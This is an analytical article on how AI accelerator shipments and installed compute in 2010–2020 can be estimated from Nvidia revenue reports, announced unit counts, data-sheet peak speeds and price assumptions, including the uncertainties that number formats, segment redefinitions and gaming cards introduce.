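# Sources for AI Chip Shipments and Installed Compute, 2010 to 2020, and How Reliable They Are

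## What a record of AI chips has to count

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that do the parallel arithmetic of machine learning much faster than an ordinary central processor (CPU). Between 2010 and 2020, most of them were graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. The American company Nvidia dominated GPU sales to data centers. Google added its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 2015. A record of AI chips for this period has to count both how many were shipped and the total computing power of those in operation.

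There is no direct count of AI chips for the decade, so every figure is an estimate put together from company accounts, customs records, lists of supercomputers and other evidence collected for different purposes. That evidence is thin for the first half of the decade and improves sharply between about 2015 and 2017.

Even specialist databases miss most of the years from 2010 to 2020. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. Its figures are estimates because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. Epoch AI's separate quarterly table of Nvidia chips starts at the end of 2012 but shows only zeros until 2017. Nvidia had been shipping its Tesla line of data-center GPUs since 2006, according to HPCwire's *NVIDIA Unveils 1.3 Teraflop GPU for Supercomputing*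 (2012), so those zeros reflect missing data rather than a lack of chips.

Forecasters want the series to measure how fast the supply of compute grew and what share of it the largest training runs used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the training compute of the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. Epoch AI estimates that the installed compute of Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. If both rates held over the same years, the share of installed compute used by the largest runs would grow about 1.8 times a year. If those runs started at a thousandth of installed compute, they would need all of it about 12 years later. How long such growth can last therefore depends on the starting share, so forecasters need data from the 2010s.

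Economic models also need a level of compute to start from. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, bases its initial stock on two earlier estimates of the world's compute, one of about 10²⁹ operations and the other of at most 3 × 10²⁹ a year. Both estimates are based on the number of chips sold and the speeds on their data sheets. *GATE* divides by ten because AI training could not in practice use all of that capacity, and allows for an error of a factor of about ten in either direction.

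### Shipments, installed base and installed compute

Shipments, installed base and installed compute are easy to confuse. Shipments are the units a maker delivers to its customers in a period, whether or not anyone has switched them on. The installed base is the number of units in operation at a given date, which equals past shipments minus the units that their owners have retired or not yet deployed. Installed compute is the installed base multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the theoretical maximum number of floating-point operations it can do per second (FLOP/s).

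In symbols, installed compute at time *t* is

$$C(t)=\sum_{i}\sum_{s\le t} N_i(s)\times r_i(s,t)\times P_i$$

where *N* is the number of chips of type *i* shipped at date *s*, *r* is the share of those chips still running at time *t*, and *P* is the peak speed of one chip. Suppose, for illustration, that a maker shipped 100,000 boards in 2015, each with a peak of 8.74 trillion FLOP/s, and that 80 per cent of them still ran in 2018. They would contribute about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to the 2018 total.

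Any of the three factors can be wrong. The number of units is usually the least reliable, since analysts often have to estimate it by dividing a revenue figure by an uncertain average selling price. Even a published count can mislead if it is unclear whether a unit is a GPU or a board. The board in the example has the speed of Nvidia's K80, which carries two GPUs, as The Register's *Nvidia doubles Tesla grunt at SC14* (2014) reported at its launch. If the 100,000 units were GPUs rather than boards, their contribution would be half as large.

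The share of chips still running depends on how long owners keep them, and the best evidence on this comes from energy studies. Retirements matter less when the stock grows fast. If installed compute grows 2.3 times a year without retirements, chips more than four years old provide less than 4 per cent of it, so scrapping them all would hardly change the total. Epoch AI ignores retirements in its sales database for a similar reason. The argument is weaker for the number of installed chips, which grows more slowly than compute because part of the growth in compute comes from faster chips. If that number grew 1.5 times a year without retirements, about a fifth of the chips would be more than four years old.

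Delays also make the installed base smaller than past shipments, because some delivered chips can't run until a building, power or a network is ready. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, so its totals are somewhat higher than the true installed base.

A constant error does less harm than one that changes over time. An analyst who misses half of all units every year will underestimate the level by a factor of two but get the growth rate exactly right. If the analyst instead misses nearly everything before 2015 and little after 2017, part of the boom they find will come from better records.

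### Peak speed and the number format

Makers print the third factor, peak speed, on their data sheets, but a chip has several peak speeds, one for each number format. FP64, FP32 and FP16 store a number in 64, 32 and 16 bits. Scientific simulation often needs FP64, while machine learning tolerates much less precision. The table gives the peak speeds of the decade's main data-center GPUs in trillions of FLOP/s (TFLOPS).

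| Card | Launch | FP64 | FP32 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2090 (Fermi generation) | 2011 | at least 0.43 | 1.33 | (1.33) |
| K20X | November 2012 | 1.31 | 3.95 | (3.95) |
| K80 (two GPUs) | November 2014 | 2.91 | 8.74 | (8.74) |
| P100 | 2016 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 31.4; 125 with tensor cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 9.7; 19.5 with tensor cores | 19.5; 156 as TF32 | 78; 312 with tensor cores |

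The last three rows follow the comparison Nvidia (2020) published with the A100. The K80's speeds come from Nvidia's November 2014 product sheet, the K20X's from HPCwire, and the M2090's FP32 speed from Smith's *NVIDIA Launches Tesla K20 & K20X* (2012). The M2090's FP64 entry is a lower bound based on a matrix test Nvidia ran. The Register's *Nvidia launches not one but two Kepler2 GPU coprocessors* (2012) reports that the card reached 0.43 TFLOPS in that test.

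Figures in parentheses are substitutes for missing FP16 speeds. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the FP32 speed for older cards. The tensor cores that Nvidia introduced with the V100 multiply small matrices in one step, and matrix multiplication is the main operation in neural networks.

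The gain in peak speed from the P100 to the V100 depends on the number format. At FP32 the peak rises from 10.6 to 15.7 TFLOPS, or about 1.5 times. At FP16 it rises from 21.2 to 125 TFLOPS, or about 6 times. The tensor cores account for nearly all of the difference, since without them the FP16 peak also rises only 1.5 times. Nvidia's white paper on the V100 (2017) advertised a gain of up to 12 times for training, comparing the V100's tensor speed with the P100's FP32 speed.

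If the owner of 100,000 P100s adds 100,000 V100s, the fleet's installed compute grows by a factor of 2.5 when measured at FP32, but by a factor of 6.9 when measured at FP16 with tensor cores.

Over a longer span, the measured gain depends even more on the number format. From the K20X to the A100, the peak of a single card rises about 5 times at FP32 without tensor cores, 7 times at FP64 without them, and 79 times on the FP16 measure. FP32 speed became ambiguous in 2020, because the A100 can take FP32 data as input and multiply it at reduced internal precision, in a format that Nvidia named TF32, at 156 TFLOPS. The A100 is 10 times as fast as the V100 if TF32 counts as FP32, but only 1.25 times as fast if it doesn't.

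A newer chip can be faster in one number format and slower in another. Nvidia's white paper lists the K40 at 5 TFLOPS in FP32 and 1.7 in FP64, and the later M40 at 6.8 in FP32 and 0.21 in FP64. A data center that replaced its K40s with the same number of M40s gained about a third in FP32 capacity and lost about seven-eighths of its FP64 capacity.

The right format depends on the purpose. FP16 with tensor cores measures what the hardware could have done for AI, but it overstates what many users got. Nvidia acknowledged in 2020 that FP32 without tensor cores was still the default for AI training when the A100 appeared. Programmers could switch to a mixture of FP16 and FP32 with a few lines of code, but not all did. For a series that covers the whole decade, it is more careful to report FP32 and FP16 side by side.

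Analysts studying more recent years often avoid the problem by converting everything into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 chip) that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations for the conversion and notes that the choice of format matters little in most cases, because peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. The V100 is an exception because its 8-bit speed is half its FP16 tensor speed. Nvidia's comparison lists 62 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the V100 and 624 trillion for the A100, so a V100 counts as a tenth of an A100 at 8 bits but two-fifths of one at FP16. A total in H100-equivalents for 2018 or 2019, when V100s were the newest large cards in the stock, therefore means little unless the format is stated.

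Other uncertainties in peak speed are small by comparison. NVIDIA's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (July 2017) gives a tensor peak of 120 TFLOPS, and the August white paper gives 125. NVIDIA's later data sheet (2018) gives 112 for the version of the card that plugs into an ordinary server slot. A compute estimate based on a unit count that does not separate the versions can be off by about a tenth.

A chip's peak speed also differs from its speed in practice. Nvidia calculates peak speeds at a boosted clock rate, and Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a chip can hold that rate only for a limited time. The K20X reached 1.22 TFLOPS, or 93 per cent of its FP64 peak, on the matrix test in The Register's report, but that test suits the hardware unusually well. Peak speed remains the common measure because, unlike any benchmark, it is available for every card and comparable across years.

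### Choices of scope

Analysts with the same evidence can publish different totals because they count different things. One choice is whether to include all data-center GPUs or only those that did AI work. This matters most in the early years. HPCwire described the K20X as a product for supercomputing, and The Register said the K80 was aimed at data analytics and scientific computing. Nvidia's sheet for the K80 lists software for molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics, finance and film production. It includes the deep-learning libraries Caffe and Theano as two entries under data analytics, though Caffe is also one of the benchmarks in the sheet's performance chart. By 2018 Nvidia was presenting the V100 primarily as a deep-learning product, though also for simulation and graphics. A series that treats every data-center GPU as an AI chip will therefore overstate AI compute early in the decade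 and understate its growth. Sales figures can't correct this, because the same card could be used both to run climate models and to train neural networks.

Smaller data-center cards also make it hard to convert a total in units into FLOP/s without knowing the mix of cards. Each one counts the same as a V100 in a unit total but adds far less compute. Nvidia sold the M4, P4 and T4 largely for inference (running a trained model to answer requests), and other cards in the range mainly for graphics on remote desktops. Del Sozzo and colleagues include such cards among their 102 data-center GPUs, whose rated power runs from 60 to 1,100 watts. The mix matters even within one generation. Nvidia's sheet for its K series lists an FP64 peak of 0.19 TFLOPS for the K10 and 1.17 for the K20.

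Estimates of how fast chips improved also depend on which devices are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP16 peak speed rose by 62 per cent a year across Nvidia's data-center GPUs, while Epoch AI's earlier figure was 36 per cent. They attribute the difference to Epoch AI's wider sample of 170 devices, which includes seldom-used ones, and to its separate analysis of tensor and ordinary speeds. Over ten years, the higher rate compounds to an improvement of about 125 times and the lower rate to about 22 times. The narrower sample is probably better for estimating the installed stock, since it covers the cards that data centers mostly bought, but neither rate weights chips by the number sold.

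The total also depends on how many gaming cards are counted. They have the same basic design as data-center GPUs, and many researchers trained models on them, but most buyers used them to play games. Leaving them out would miss AI work, especially in universities, but they would far outnumber the other chips in the record if all of them were counted.

CPUs are the largest omission. They ran much of the inference in these years, on servers that companies had bought for general use. Early in the decade, they were not far behind GPUs in speed. In a matrix test reported by The Register, an eight-core Intel Xeon reached 0.17 TFLOPS at FP64. The M2090 was about two and a half times as fast, and the K20X about seven times.

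The gap then widened. Nvidia's 2018 data sheet claimed that a V100 could process 47 times as many images as a CPU server on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and that a P100 could process 15 times as many. At the V100's ratio, 470,000 CPU servers running inference would match 10,000 V100s. Nvidia chose both the task and the server used for comparison, so the typical advantage was probably smaller and the CPUs' contribution larger. Sales figures for server CPUs cannot show how large that contribution was, because they do not separate inference from the databases and web pages that the same machines handled. A record of accelerators is therefore a lower bound on the hardware that ran AI, and the shortfall is probably greatest for inference before the V100.

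## Nvidia's revenue reports and announced unit counts

Nvidia dominated the market and reported revenue every quarter, so its accounts are the main source for any record of AI chips in this decade. Epoch AI's later reconstructions of the installed stock also start from this revenue. To convert revenue into chip counts, an analyst has to know which products brought in the money and what each one sold for, and Nvidia disclosed little about either. It announced the number of Tesla GPUs it had shipped for only two dates, 2008 and March 2015.

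Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January (Our World in Data, *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment*, 2026). Fiscal 2018 therefore ran from about February 2017 to January 2018, and analysts usually treat it as calendar 2017. The one-month difference matters only when revenue is changing. In fiscal 2018 revenue more than doubled, which works out to growth of about 7 per cent a month.

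### From a professional segment to a Data Center line

At the start of the decade Nvidia published no revenue figure for Tesla. Its *Fiscal Year 2011 Form 10-K*, the annual filing with the US securities regulator, divides the company into a GPU business, a Professional Solutions Business and a Consumer Products Business. Tesla was in the professional segment with Nvidia's Quadro workstation graphics cards, and an outsider cannot separate the two products' revenue.

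In NVIDIA's *2013 Annual Review* (2013), the chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, told shareholders that Tesla revenue had grown 37 per cent in fiscal 2013, but he gave no amount. Single orders could change the total substantially. In fiscal 2013, for example, the 18,688 Tesla GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would have brought in $37 million to $75 million at $2,000 to $4,000 each. There is therefore little reason to assume that Tesla revenue in fiscal 2013 equalled the $183 million of fiscal 2014. If it did, the figure for fiscal 2012 would have been about $134 million.

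Nvidia gave dollar figures in March 2015, when a vice president told investors that Tesla sales had reached $279 million in fiscal 2015, up 53 per cent from $183 million. The Next Platform, a trade publication on data-center hardware, noticed that Nvidia's chief financial officer had given the same figure for a division called HPC and Cloud (HPC is high-performance computing, mostly scientific simulation), and concluded that this was another name for Tesla. NVIDIA (2015) still used the HPC and Cloud heading in its results release of May 2015.

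Within a year Nvidia had replaced that line with a broader one called Datacenter, later Data Center. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Q4 FY 2016 Results* notes that the new line also included GRID, a product that lets office workers run graphics-heavy desktops on a remote server, and reports Datacenter revenue of $97 million for the quarter that ended in January 2016.

Nvidia reported one quarter under both definitions, which shows the effect of the change. In the company's May 2015 call with analysts, transcribed in *輝達 (NVDA) 2016 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (NVIDIA, 2015), the chief financial officer gave HPC and Cloud revenue of $79 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2016 and discussed GRID under a different heading, Enterprise. A year later, *NVIDIA Announces Q1 FY 2017 Results* (Howse, 2016) reported Datacenter revenue of $143 million, up 63 per cent. That growth rate implies about $88 million for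 the earlier quarter, so the new definition added about $9 million, or 11 per cent.

If the same ratio held throughout fiscal 2015, that year's revenue on the wider definition would have been about $310 million, and growth in fiscal 2016 would have been about 9 per cent. Comparing $279 million with the next year's $339 million gives 22 per cent, but more than half of that would come from the change in definition.

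The table gives the series up to fiscal 2021. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* supplies the figures for fiscal 2016 and 2017, and its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2021 Results* supplies those for fiscal 2020 and 2021. The fiscal 2019 figure comes from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Closes Out Q4 & FY2021 With Another Round of Record Earnings*. For fiscal 2018, Fortune (2018) reported $1.9 billion, up 133 per cent; applying that growth to the fiscal 2017 figure gives about $1,930 million.

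| Fiscal year | Roughly calendar | Line | Revenue ($ million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2013 | HPC and Cloud (Tesla) | 183 | unknown |
| 2015 | 2014 | HPC and Cloud (Tesla) | 279 | 53% |
| 2016 | 2015 | Data Center, with GRID | 339 | about 9%, like for like |
| 2017 | 2016 | Data Center, with GRID and DGX | 830 | 145% |
| 2018 | 2017 | same | about 1,930 | 133% |
| 2019 | 2018 | same | 2,932 | about 52% |
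| 2020 | 2019 | same | 2,983 | 2% |
| 2021 | 2020 | same, plus Mellanox | 6,696 | 124% |
| 2021 | 2020 | same, less Mellanox (estimate) | about 5,030 | about 69% |

Data-center revenue grew almost sixfold between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2018. It was flat in fiscal 2020, but the installed base could still have grown, since customers spent as much that year as in the year before. The annual total also doesn't show that sales were recovering. The Next Platform's *The Datacenter Has An Appetite For GPU Compute* (February 2020) reported that sales had slumped a little more than a year earlier, and that revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2020 was 43 per cent higher than in the same quarter of fiscal 2019.

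Data Center is one of Nvidia's "market platforms", a revenue breakdown that the company published alongside its formal reporting segments, and the two are easy to confuse. In fiscal 2017 the GPU segment brought in $5,822 million, seven times the Data Center figure, because it also included gaming and workstation cards. In fiscal 2021 the two formal segments were Graphics and Compute & Networking. Compute & Networking is similar to Data Center but not identical, and its revenue was 2 per cent higher than Data Center's in fiscal 2021 and 10 per cent higher in fiscal 2020.

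Nvidia regrouped its markets in 2026, and its recast revenue table goes back only to fiscal 2025. Anyone studying the 2010s has to use the original releases or a compilation such as Our World in Data's, which starts with fiscal 2015. That compilation uses data-center revenue as Nvidia reported it, so it keeps the break in the series from the Mellanox acquisition. It also labels the whole series "Data centers and AI", which does not fit the early years, when most sales were for scientific computing.

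### What the Data Center line mixes

The Data Center revenue line combines Tesla cards with GRID products, complete servers and, from 2020, networking equipment. Nvidia rarely published a breakdown. The Next Platform offered several, which vary in quality. In the table below, every figure except the Data Center totals comes from The Next Platform's *The Embiggening Bite That GPUs Take Out Of Datacenter Compute* (May 2017).

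| Quarter | Data Center total ($ million) | Tesla | GRID | Standing of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 fiscal 2015 | not in Nvidia's releases of the time | 57 | negligible | The Next Platform gives no source |
| Q4 fiscal 2016 | 97 | 60 | 37 | The Next Platform gives no source |
| Q4 fiscal 2017 | 296 | 222 | 74 (remainder) | The Next Platform's own estimate |

The Next Platform's Tesla figure of $57 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2015 does not quite fit Nvidia's own statements. Nvidia's chief financial officer reported HPC and Cloud revenue of $79 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2016, up 57 per cent, which implies about $50 million a year earlier. Adding 11 per cent for GRID gives $56 million, so The Next Platform's figure is probably the Data Center line as Nvidia later redefined it, which includes a little GRID revenue.

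The split for the last quarter of fiscal 2016 is also doubtful. If the redefinition added only $9 million of GRID revenue to the first quarter of that year, GRID revenue would have had to quadruple in three quarters to reach $37 million. This is possible, since Nvidia said in May 2015 that the number of companies using GRID in production had risen from just over 30 to more than 250 within a year. Alternatively, The Next Platform may have divided revenue between Tesla and GRID differently.

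The $222 million estimate leaves $74 million for GRID, twice the $37 million of a year earlier, and The Next Platform wrote in the same article that it assumed GRID was doubling. Tesla revenue would have been $259 million if GRID had stayed level, or about $183 million if GRID had tripled along with the Data Center line. The estimate could be about 17 per cent too high or too low, and further off if the $37 million is wrong. It also counts Nvidia's DGX servers as Tesla.

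A DGX is a complete machine with CPUs, memory and networking as well as GPUs, so each GPU inside one brings in more revenue than a GPU sold on its own. Nvidia did not publish DGX sales. In 2020 The Next Platform guessed that DGX servers and the related HGX subsystems made up 20 to 25 per cent of Data Center revenue, or $600 million to $750 million a year.

Nvidia released a few prices in March 2019, in the small print of a slide reproduced in The Next Platform's *The Still Expanding Market For GPU Compute*. They put a DGX-1 at $120,000, or $15,000 for each of its eight V100s, and imply about $9,000 for a V100 in an ordinary server. If all of fiscal 2020's revenue came from V100s, with a quarter of it through DGX machines, Nvidia would have sold about 298,000 GPUs. Pricing them all at $9,000 gives 331,000, an overcount of about 11 per cent.

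The purchase of Mellanox distorts the series more. Nvidia agreed to buy this maker of network equipment for $6.9 billion and closed the purchase in April 2020, so fiscal 2021 includes about nine months of its sales. According to Nvidia, Mellanox contributed 10 per cent of the company's $16,675 million revenue that year. If nearly all of that fell in the Data Center line, as seems likely, networking made up about $1,670 million of the line's $6,696 million, or about a quarter. Treating the full amount as chip sales would then overstate them by about a third.

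Without Mellanox, Data Center revenue growth in fiscal 2021 falls from 124 to about 69 per cent. Nvidia gave Mellanox's share of company revenue as a rounded 10 per cent, so its contribution could be anywhere from about $1,580 million to $1,750 million, and growth without it from 66 to 71 per cent. The year also had a 53rd week, which adds about 2 per cent to revenue. In the last two quarters, Mellanox instead made growth in computing products harder to see. Data Center revenue stayed at about $1,900 million, but Nvidia said that double-digit growth in those products had offset a decline at Mellanox.

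Even Tesla card revenue did not all come from AI. The Next Platform put HPC at about two-thirds of Nvidia's data-center compute sales in early 2016 and inferred that AI made up well over half by early 2020. On those shares, AI revenue grew at least 13-fold, from roughly $110 million in fiscal 2016 to at least $1.5 billion in fiscal 2020, while total data-center revenue grew about 9-fold.

The shift away from HPC probably came early. TOP500's *NVIDIA Reports Strong First Quarter on Record Datacenter Revenue* recorded that Data Center revenue nearly tripled to $409 million in the first quarter of fiscal 2018, from $143 million a year before. Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the HPC part had doubled over the same period. If HPC had been two-thirds of the $143 million, its share fell to about 47 per cent. Scientific computing was still a large part of the growth, so Data Center revenue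 growth in these years does not measure AI demand alone.

The line also leaves out some AI hardware. The Next Platform pointed out in 2015 that customers could build clusters from ordinary GPUs, and that many customers ran machine learning on Quadro cards. Nvidia counted Quadro revenue under professional visualization and GeForce revenue under gaming, regardless of how buyers used the cards.

### The two announced unit counts

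Huang gave the only running total of the decade in March 2015, at Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference. HPCwire reported him saying that Nvidia had shipped 450,000 Tesla GPUs, compared with 6,000 in 2008. *Accelerated Computing with Tesla and CUDA*, a talk by Nvidia employees Harris and Brown, gives the same two numbers on a slide. The Next Platform noted that Huang gave no total for Tesla shipments at the 2017 conference.

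Both numbers are less precise than they look. HPCwire presents the 6,000 as shipments in 2008, while The Next Platform wrote in November 2015 that they were sales in a fiscal year ending in January. Fiscal 2008 ended in January 2008, so the two periods are almost a year apart. It is also unclear whether the numbers count GPUs or boards. Harris and Brown's slide gives a count of "Tesla GPUs", while The Next Platform refers to accelerators, which could mean boards. The two counts would differ because some boards, such as the K10 and K80, carried two GPUs.

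The Next Platform also describes the 6,000 units as "Fermi" cards, which cannot be right because Fermi cards reached the market in 2010. Del Sozzo and colleagues date the Fermi generation to that year and place the earlier C870 and C1060 cards in the generation that began in 2006. The error would distort any estimate of total compute made by multiplying units by speed. The Fermi-based M2090 reached 0.43 TFLOPS in an FP64 test, and 6,000 cards at that speed would have had about 2,600 TFLOPS, while Nvidia's figure for 2008 was 77 TFLOPS.

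Nvidia published a computing speed with each count, 77 TFLOPS for 2008 and 54,000 TFLOPS (54 petaflops) for 2015. HPCwire's report gives the second figure as 54 "petabytes", which is a unit of storage. If the 54 petaflops were the combined speed of all 450,000 GPUs, they would have averaged 0.12 TFLOPS each. The K20X had a peak of 1.31 TFLOPS at FP64, about 11 times as much. Old and slow cards, and some newer ones that were weak at FP64, would lower the average, but they can't explain a gap this large. Titan's 18,688 GPUs, 4 per cent of the announced total, would alone supply 24.5 petaflops at the K20X's peak speed, or 45 per cent of the 54.

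The figure probably covers only supercomputers on public lists. Harris and Brown label it "Supercomputing Teraflops", and HPCwire describes it as computing power for supercomputers and high-performance computing centers. In the June 2015 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, The Next Platform counted 48 machines with Tesla accelerators and a combined FP64 peak of 92.5 petaflops. This is higher than 54 petaflops but of the same order of magnitude. The machines' CPUs may explain part of the difference, and Nvidia may have used measured speeds or an earlier list.

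If every GPU behind the 54 petaflops had been a K20X, there would have been about 41,000 of them, or 9 per cent of the units shipped. The 54 petaflops therefore cannot be used to estimate the total computing power that Nvidia had sold by 2015. As a rough comparison, 450,000 cards with the M2090's tested speed would have had about 190 petaflops.

### From revenue to units

An analyst who wants shipments for a year without an announcement has to compute

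$$N=\frac{s\times R}{p}$$

where *N* is the number of GPUs shipped, *R* is Data Center revenue, *s* is the share of that revenue that came from GPUs, and *p* is Nvidia's average revenue per GPU. *R* is accurate to within a per cent or so. The share *s* is uncertain by a factor of perhaps 1.4 in fiscal 2016 and 2017, judging by The Next Platform's splits and the alternatives to them. The price *p* is the weakest of the three.

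The two announcements can be used to test the method on the years up to 2015. The Next Platform's figure of $57 million for the first quarter of fiscal 2015 is equivalent to $228 million a year, or 57,000 to 114,000 cards at an assumed price of $2,000 to $4,000 each. The announced totals imply 444,000 units over about seven years. That averages about 63,000 a year, which is within the range, so the revenue and the announcements are at least compatible.

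The test is weaker than it seems, because one quarter's revenue is a poor guide to a full year's. Large customers bought in bursts, often when Intel launched a new server processor, and The Next Platform warned against multiplying a quarter by four. At the same prices, full-year revenue of $279 million in fiscal 2015 implies 70,000 to 140,000 cards. The average from the announcements is below that range.

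Because shipments were growing, the seven-year average of 63,000 GPUs a year should be lower than the number shipped in the final year. If shipments had grown at a steady rate from 6,000 in fiscal 2008 and added up to 450,000 by the end of fiscal 2015, the rate would have been 62 per cent a year, and Nvidia would have shipped about 176,000 GPUs in the final year. Dividing the $279 million in revenue by 176,000 gives about $1,600 per GPU, while dividing it by 63,000 gives about $4,400. The price estimate therefore varies by a factor of almost three, depending on the assumed timing of the sales.

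Revenue from fiscal 2014 and 2015 narrows the range. Nvidia took in $462 million from Tesla in those two years. At $4,000 per GPU, that would be 115,500 GPUs, or about 58,000 a year. The other 328,500 would then have shipped from fiscal 2009 through 2013, at about 66,000 a year. Shipments would have had to fall as the business grew, and revenue in those five years would have had to average about $263 million, well above the $183 million of fiscal 2014.

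At an average of $2,000 per GPU, Nvidia would have shipped 231,000 GPUs in fiscal 2014 and 2015, or about 115,000 a year, up from an average of 43,000 a year in the previous five years. This pattern is more believable, so Nvidia's average revenue per GPU up to 2015 was probably closer to $2,000 than to $4,000. Cards could still have sold for more than that average. If Nvidia counted both GPUs on a K80, a board that sold for $4,000 would appear as two units at $2,000.

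There is no announced unit count after March 2015 to check revenue-based estimates against. In May 2017 The Next Platform guessed that Nvidia would have sold about a million Teslas by the spring of 2018, with perhaps half of them still in use. It reasoned that the first 450,000 had taken seven years to sell and that the next 500,000 would take about half as long. The guess did not use revenue, so the two can be roughly checked against each other. Data Center revenue from fiscal 2016 to 2018 came to about $3,100 million. For 500,000 units, that is an average of $6,200 each, or about $4,650 if Tesla made up three-quarters of the revenue. Both figures are far above the average before 2015. A rise is plausible because Nvidia had introduced the P100 and V100 by then, but if the true average was $3,000 and Tesla made up three-quarters of the revenue, Nvidia sold about 775,000 Teslas in those three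 years rather than 500,000.

### Launch prices, discounts and the width of the error

Launch prices are the obvious source for *p*, but Del Sozzo and colleagues, who collected them from hardware databases and other websites, report that accurate and reliable figures were not always available. They found that the launch price of each year's fastest data-center GPU rose 22.7 per cent a year from 2007 to 2025, without adjustment for inflation. Across all of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, the price rose 15 per cent a year, doubling about every five years.

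Like the speed trends from the same dataset, these averages are not weighted by the number of cards sold, and they use launch prices. Nvidia's average revenue per GPU depends on the mix of cards sold each year and on what large buyers paid.

The small print on Nvidia's 2019 slide is the best evidence on prices late in the decade. According to The Next Platform, the slide lists a server with two CPUs at about $9,000, the same server with four V100s at about $45,000, and one with four T4s at about $20,000. If the rest of the machine cost the same, each V100 added $9,000 and each T4 about $2,750. Nvidia made the slide to show how much customers could save by replacing CPU servers with GPU servers, so it had a reason to assume low GPU prices. But these prices also include the server maker's margin. If that margin was a fifth of the price, Nvidia received $7,200 for a V100.

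Discounts could lower the average further, but there is little direct evidence of their size because Nvidia did not publish what its largest customers paid. Nvidia's chief financial officer told analysts that hyperscalers, the companies that run very large fleets of data centers, accounted for just under half of Data Center sales in the last quarter of fiscal 2020. Customers of that size can usually negotiate lower prices. If half of the sales, measured at list price, were discounted by 30 per cent, average revenue per GPU would fall by 15 per cent and the unit estimate would rise by about 18 per cent.

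The mix of cards makes a larger difference. The table converts fiscal 2020 revenue of $2,983 million into units at the prices implied by Nvidia's slide, assuming all of it came from GPU sales.

| Share of revenue from V100s | Share from T4s | Average revenue per GPU | GPUs shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $9,000 | 331,000 |
| 75% | 25% | about $5,700 | 520,000 |
| 50% | 50% | about $4,200 | 708,000 |
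| 0% | 100% | $2,750 | 1,085,000 |

The same revenue could come from unit counts that differ by a factor of 3.3. Neither extreme is realistic, because Nvidia said both cards had set records for shipments and revenue in the last quarter of the year. It also said T4 shipments had quadrupled from a year earlier, so an average price that was right for fiscal 2019 would have been too high by the end of fiscal 2020. The error in total computing power is smaller than the error in units because the cheaper card is also slower.

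The Next Platform used a different method and got a similarly wide range. In February 2020 it assumed that 1 to 2 per cent of the world's 40 to 45 million servers had GPUs, with three or four in each, which gave 1.2 million to 3.6 million installed GPUs. It called these figures guesses made without real data. Nvidia's data-center revenue from fiscal 2014 to 2020 totaled about $9.5 billion. If we ignore earlier sales and retirements, that is about $7,900 per GPU for 1.2 million GPUs and $2,600 for 3.6 million. The slide's prices for the V100 and the T4 span almost the same range, so revenue alone cannot narrow the estimate much.

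The price assumption also affects estimates of growth. Excluding Mellanox, data-center revenue rose about 27-fold between fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2021. At a constant price, shipments rose by the same factor, or 61 per cent a year. If average revenue per GPU rose 15 per cent a year, the trend for Nvidia's whole range, shipments rose about tenfold, or 40 per cent a year. If average revenue per GPU followed the trend for the fastest cards, shipments rose less than sevenfold, or 31 per cent a year. The middle figure is the most reasonable default, but growing sales of cheap inference cards such as the T4 could have held down the average price, in which case shipments grew faster than 40 per cent a year.

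## Gaming cards used for AI and for mining

Much AI research in the early 2010s ran on gaming cards, which are missing from both Nvidia's Data Center revenue and its Tesla counts. The best-known example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained in 2012 on two GTX 580s from Nvidia's GeForce gaming brand.

An NVIDIA conference deck from the winter of 2014–15 compares a Google system of 1,000 CPU servers, priced at $5 million, with three servers at Stanford's AI laboratory that held 12 GPUs and cost $33,000. The Stanford servers had 18,432 cores, or 1,536 per GPU, which matches the GTX 680, a gaming card from 2012.

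Nvidia encouraged this use up to a point. In one slide of the deck, it advises programmers to "develop on GeForce, deploy on Tesla". The slide presents GeForce as the card available everywhere and Tesla as the one for clusters, with error-correcting memory, round-the-clock operation and a three-year warranty. Researchers still developing their models therefore had little reason to buy a Tesla.

Price was another reason to choose gaming cards. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) put the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti at $699 and the V100 at more than $9,000, so one V100 cost as much as 13 gaming cards. The V100 was about 20 times as fast at FP64, but neural networks rarely need that precision. According to bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres*, companies had begun to fill data centers with GeForce cards for this reason.

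### The change to the GeForce licence

In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers to prohibit their use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. (Titan was its most expensive line of consumer cards.) The restriction covers the driver rather than the card, but a card cannot reach its full speed without Nvidia's driver.

Sources disagree by about a month on when the terms changed. In a notice reproduced by the hardware news site TechPowerUp, the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet told customers that the terms had changed on November 30, 2017. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* gives the same date and concludes that the change did not affect drivers released earlier. But The Register found a copy of the licence dated December 31 without the clause. Nvidia may have changed the licence supplied with new drivers before it updated its website.

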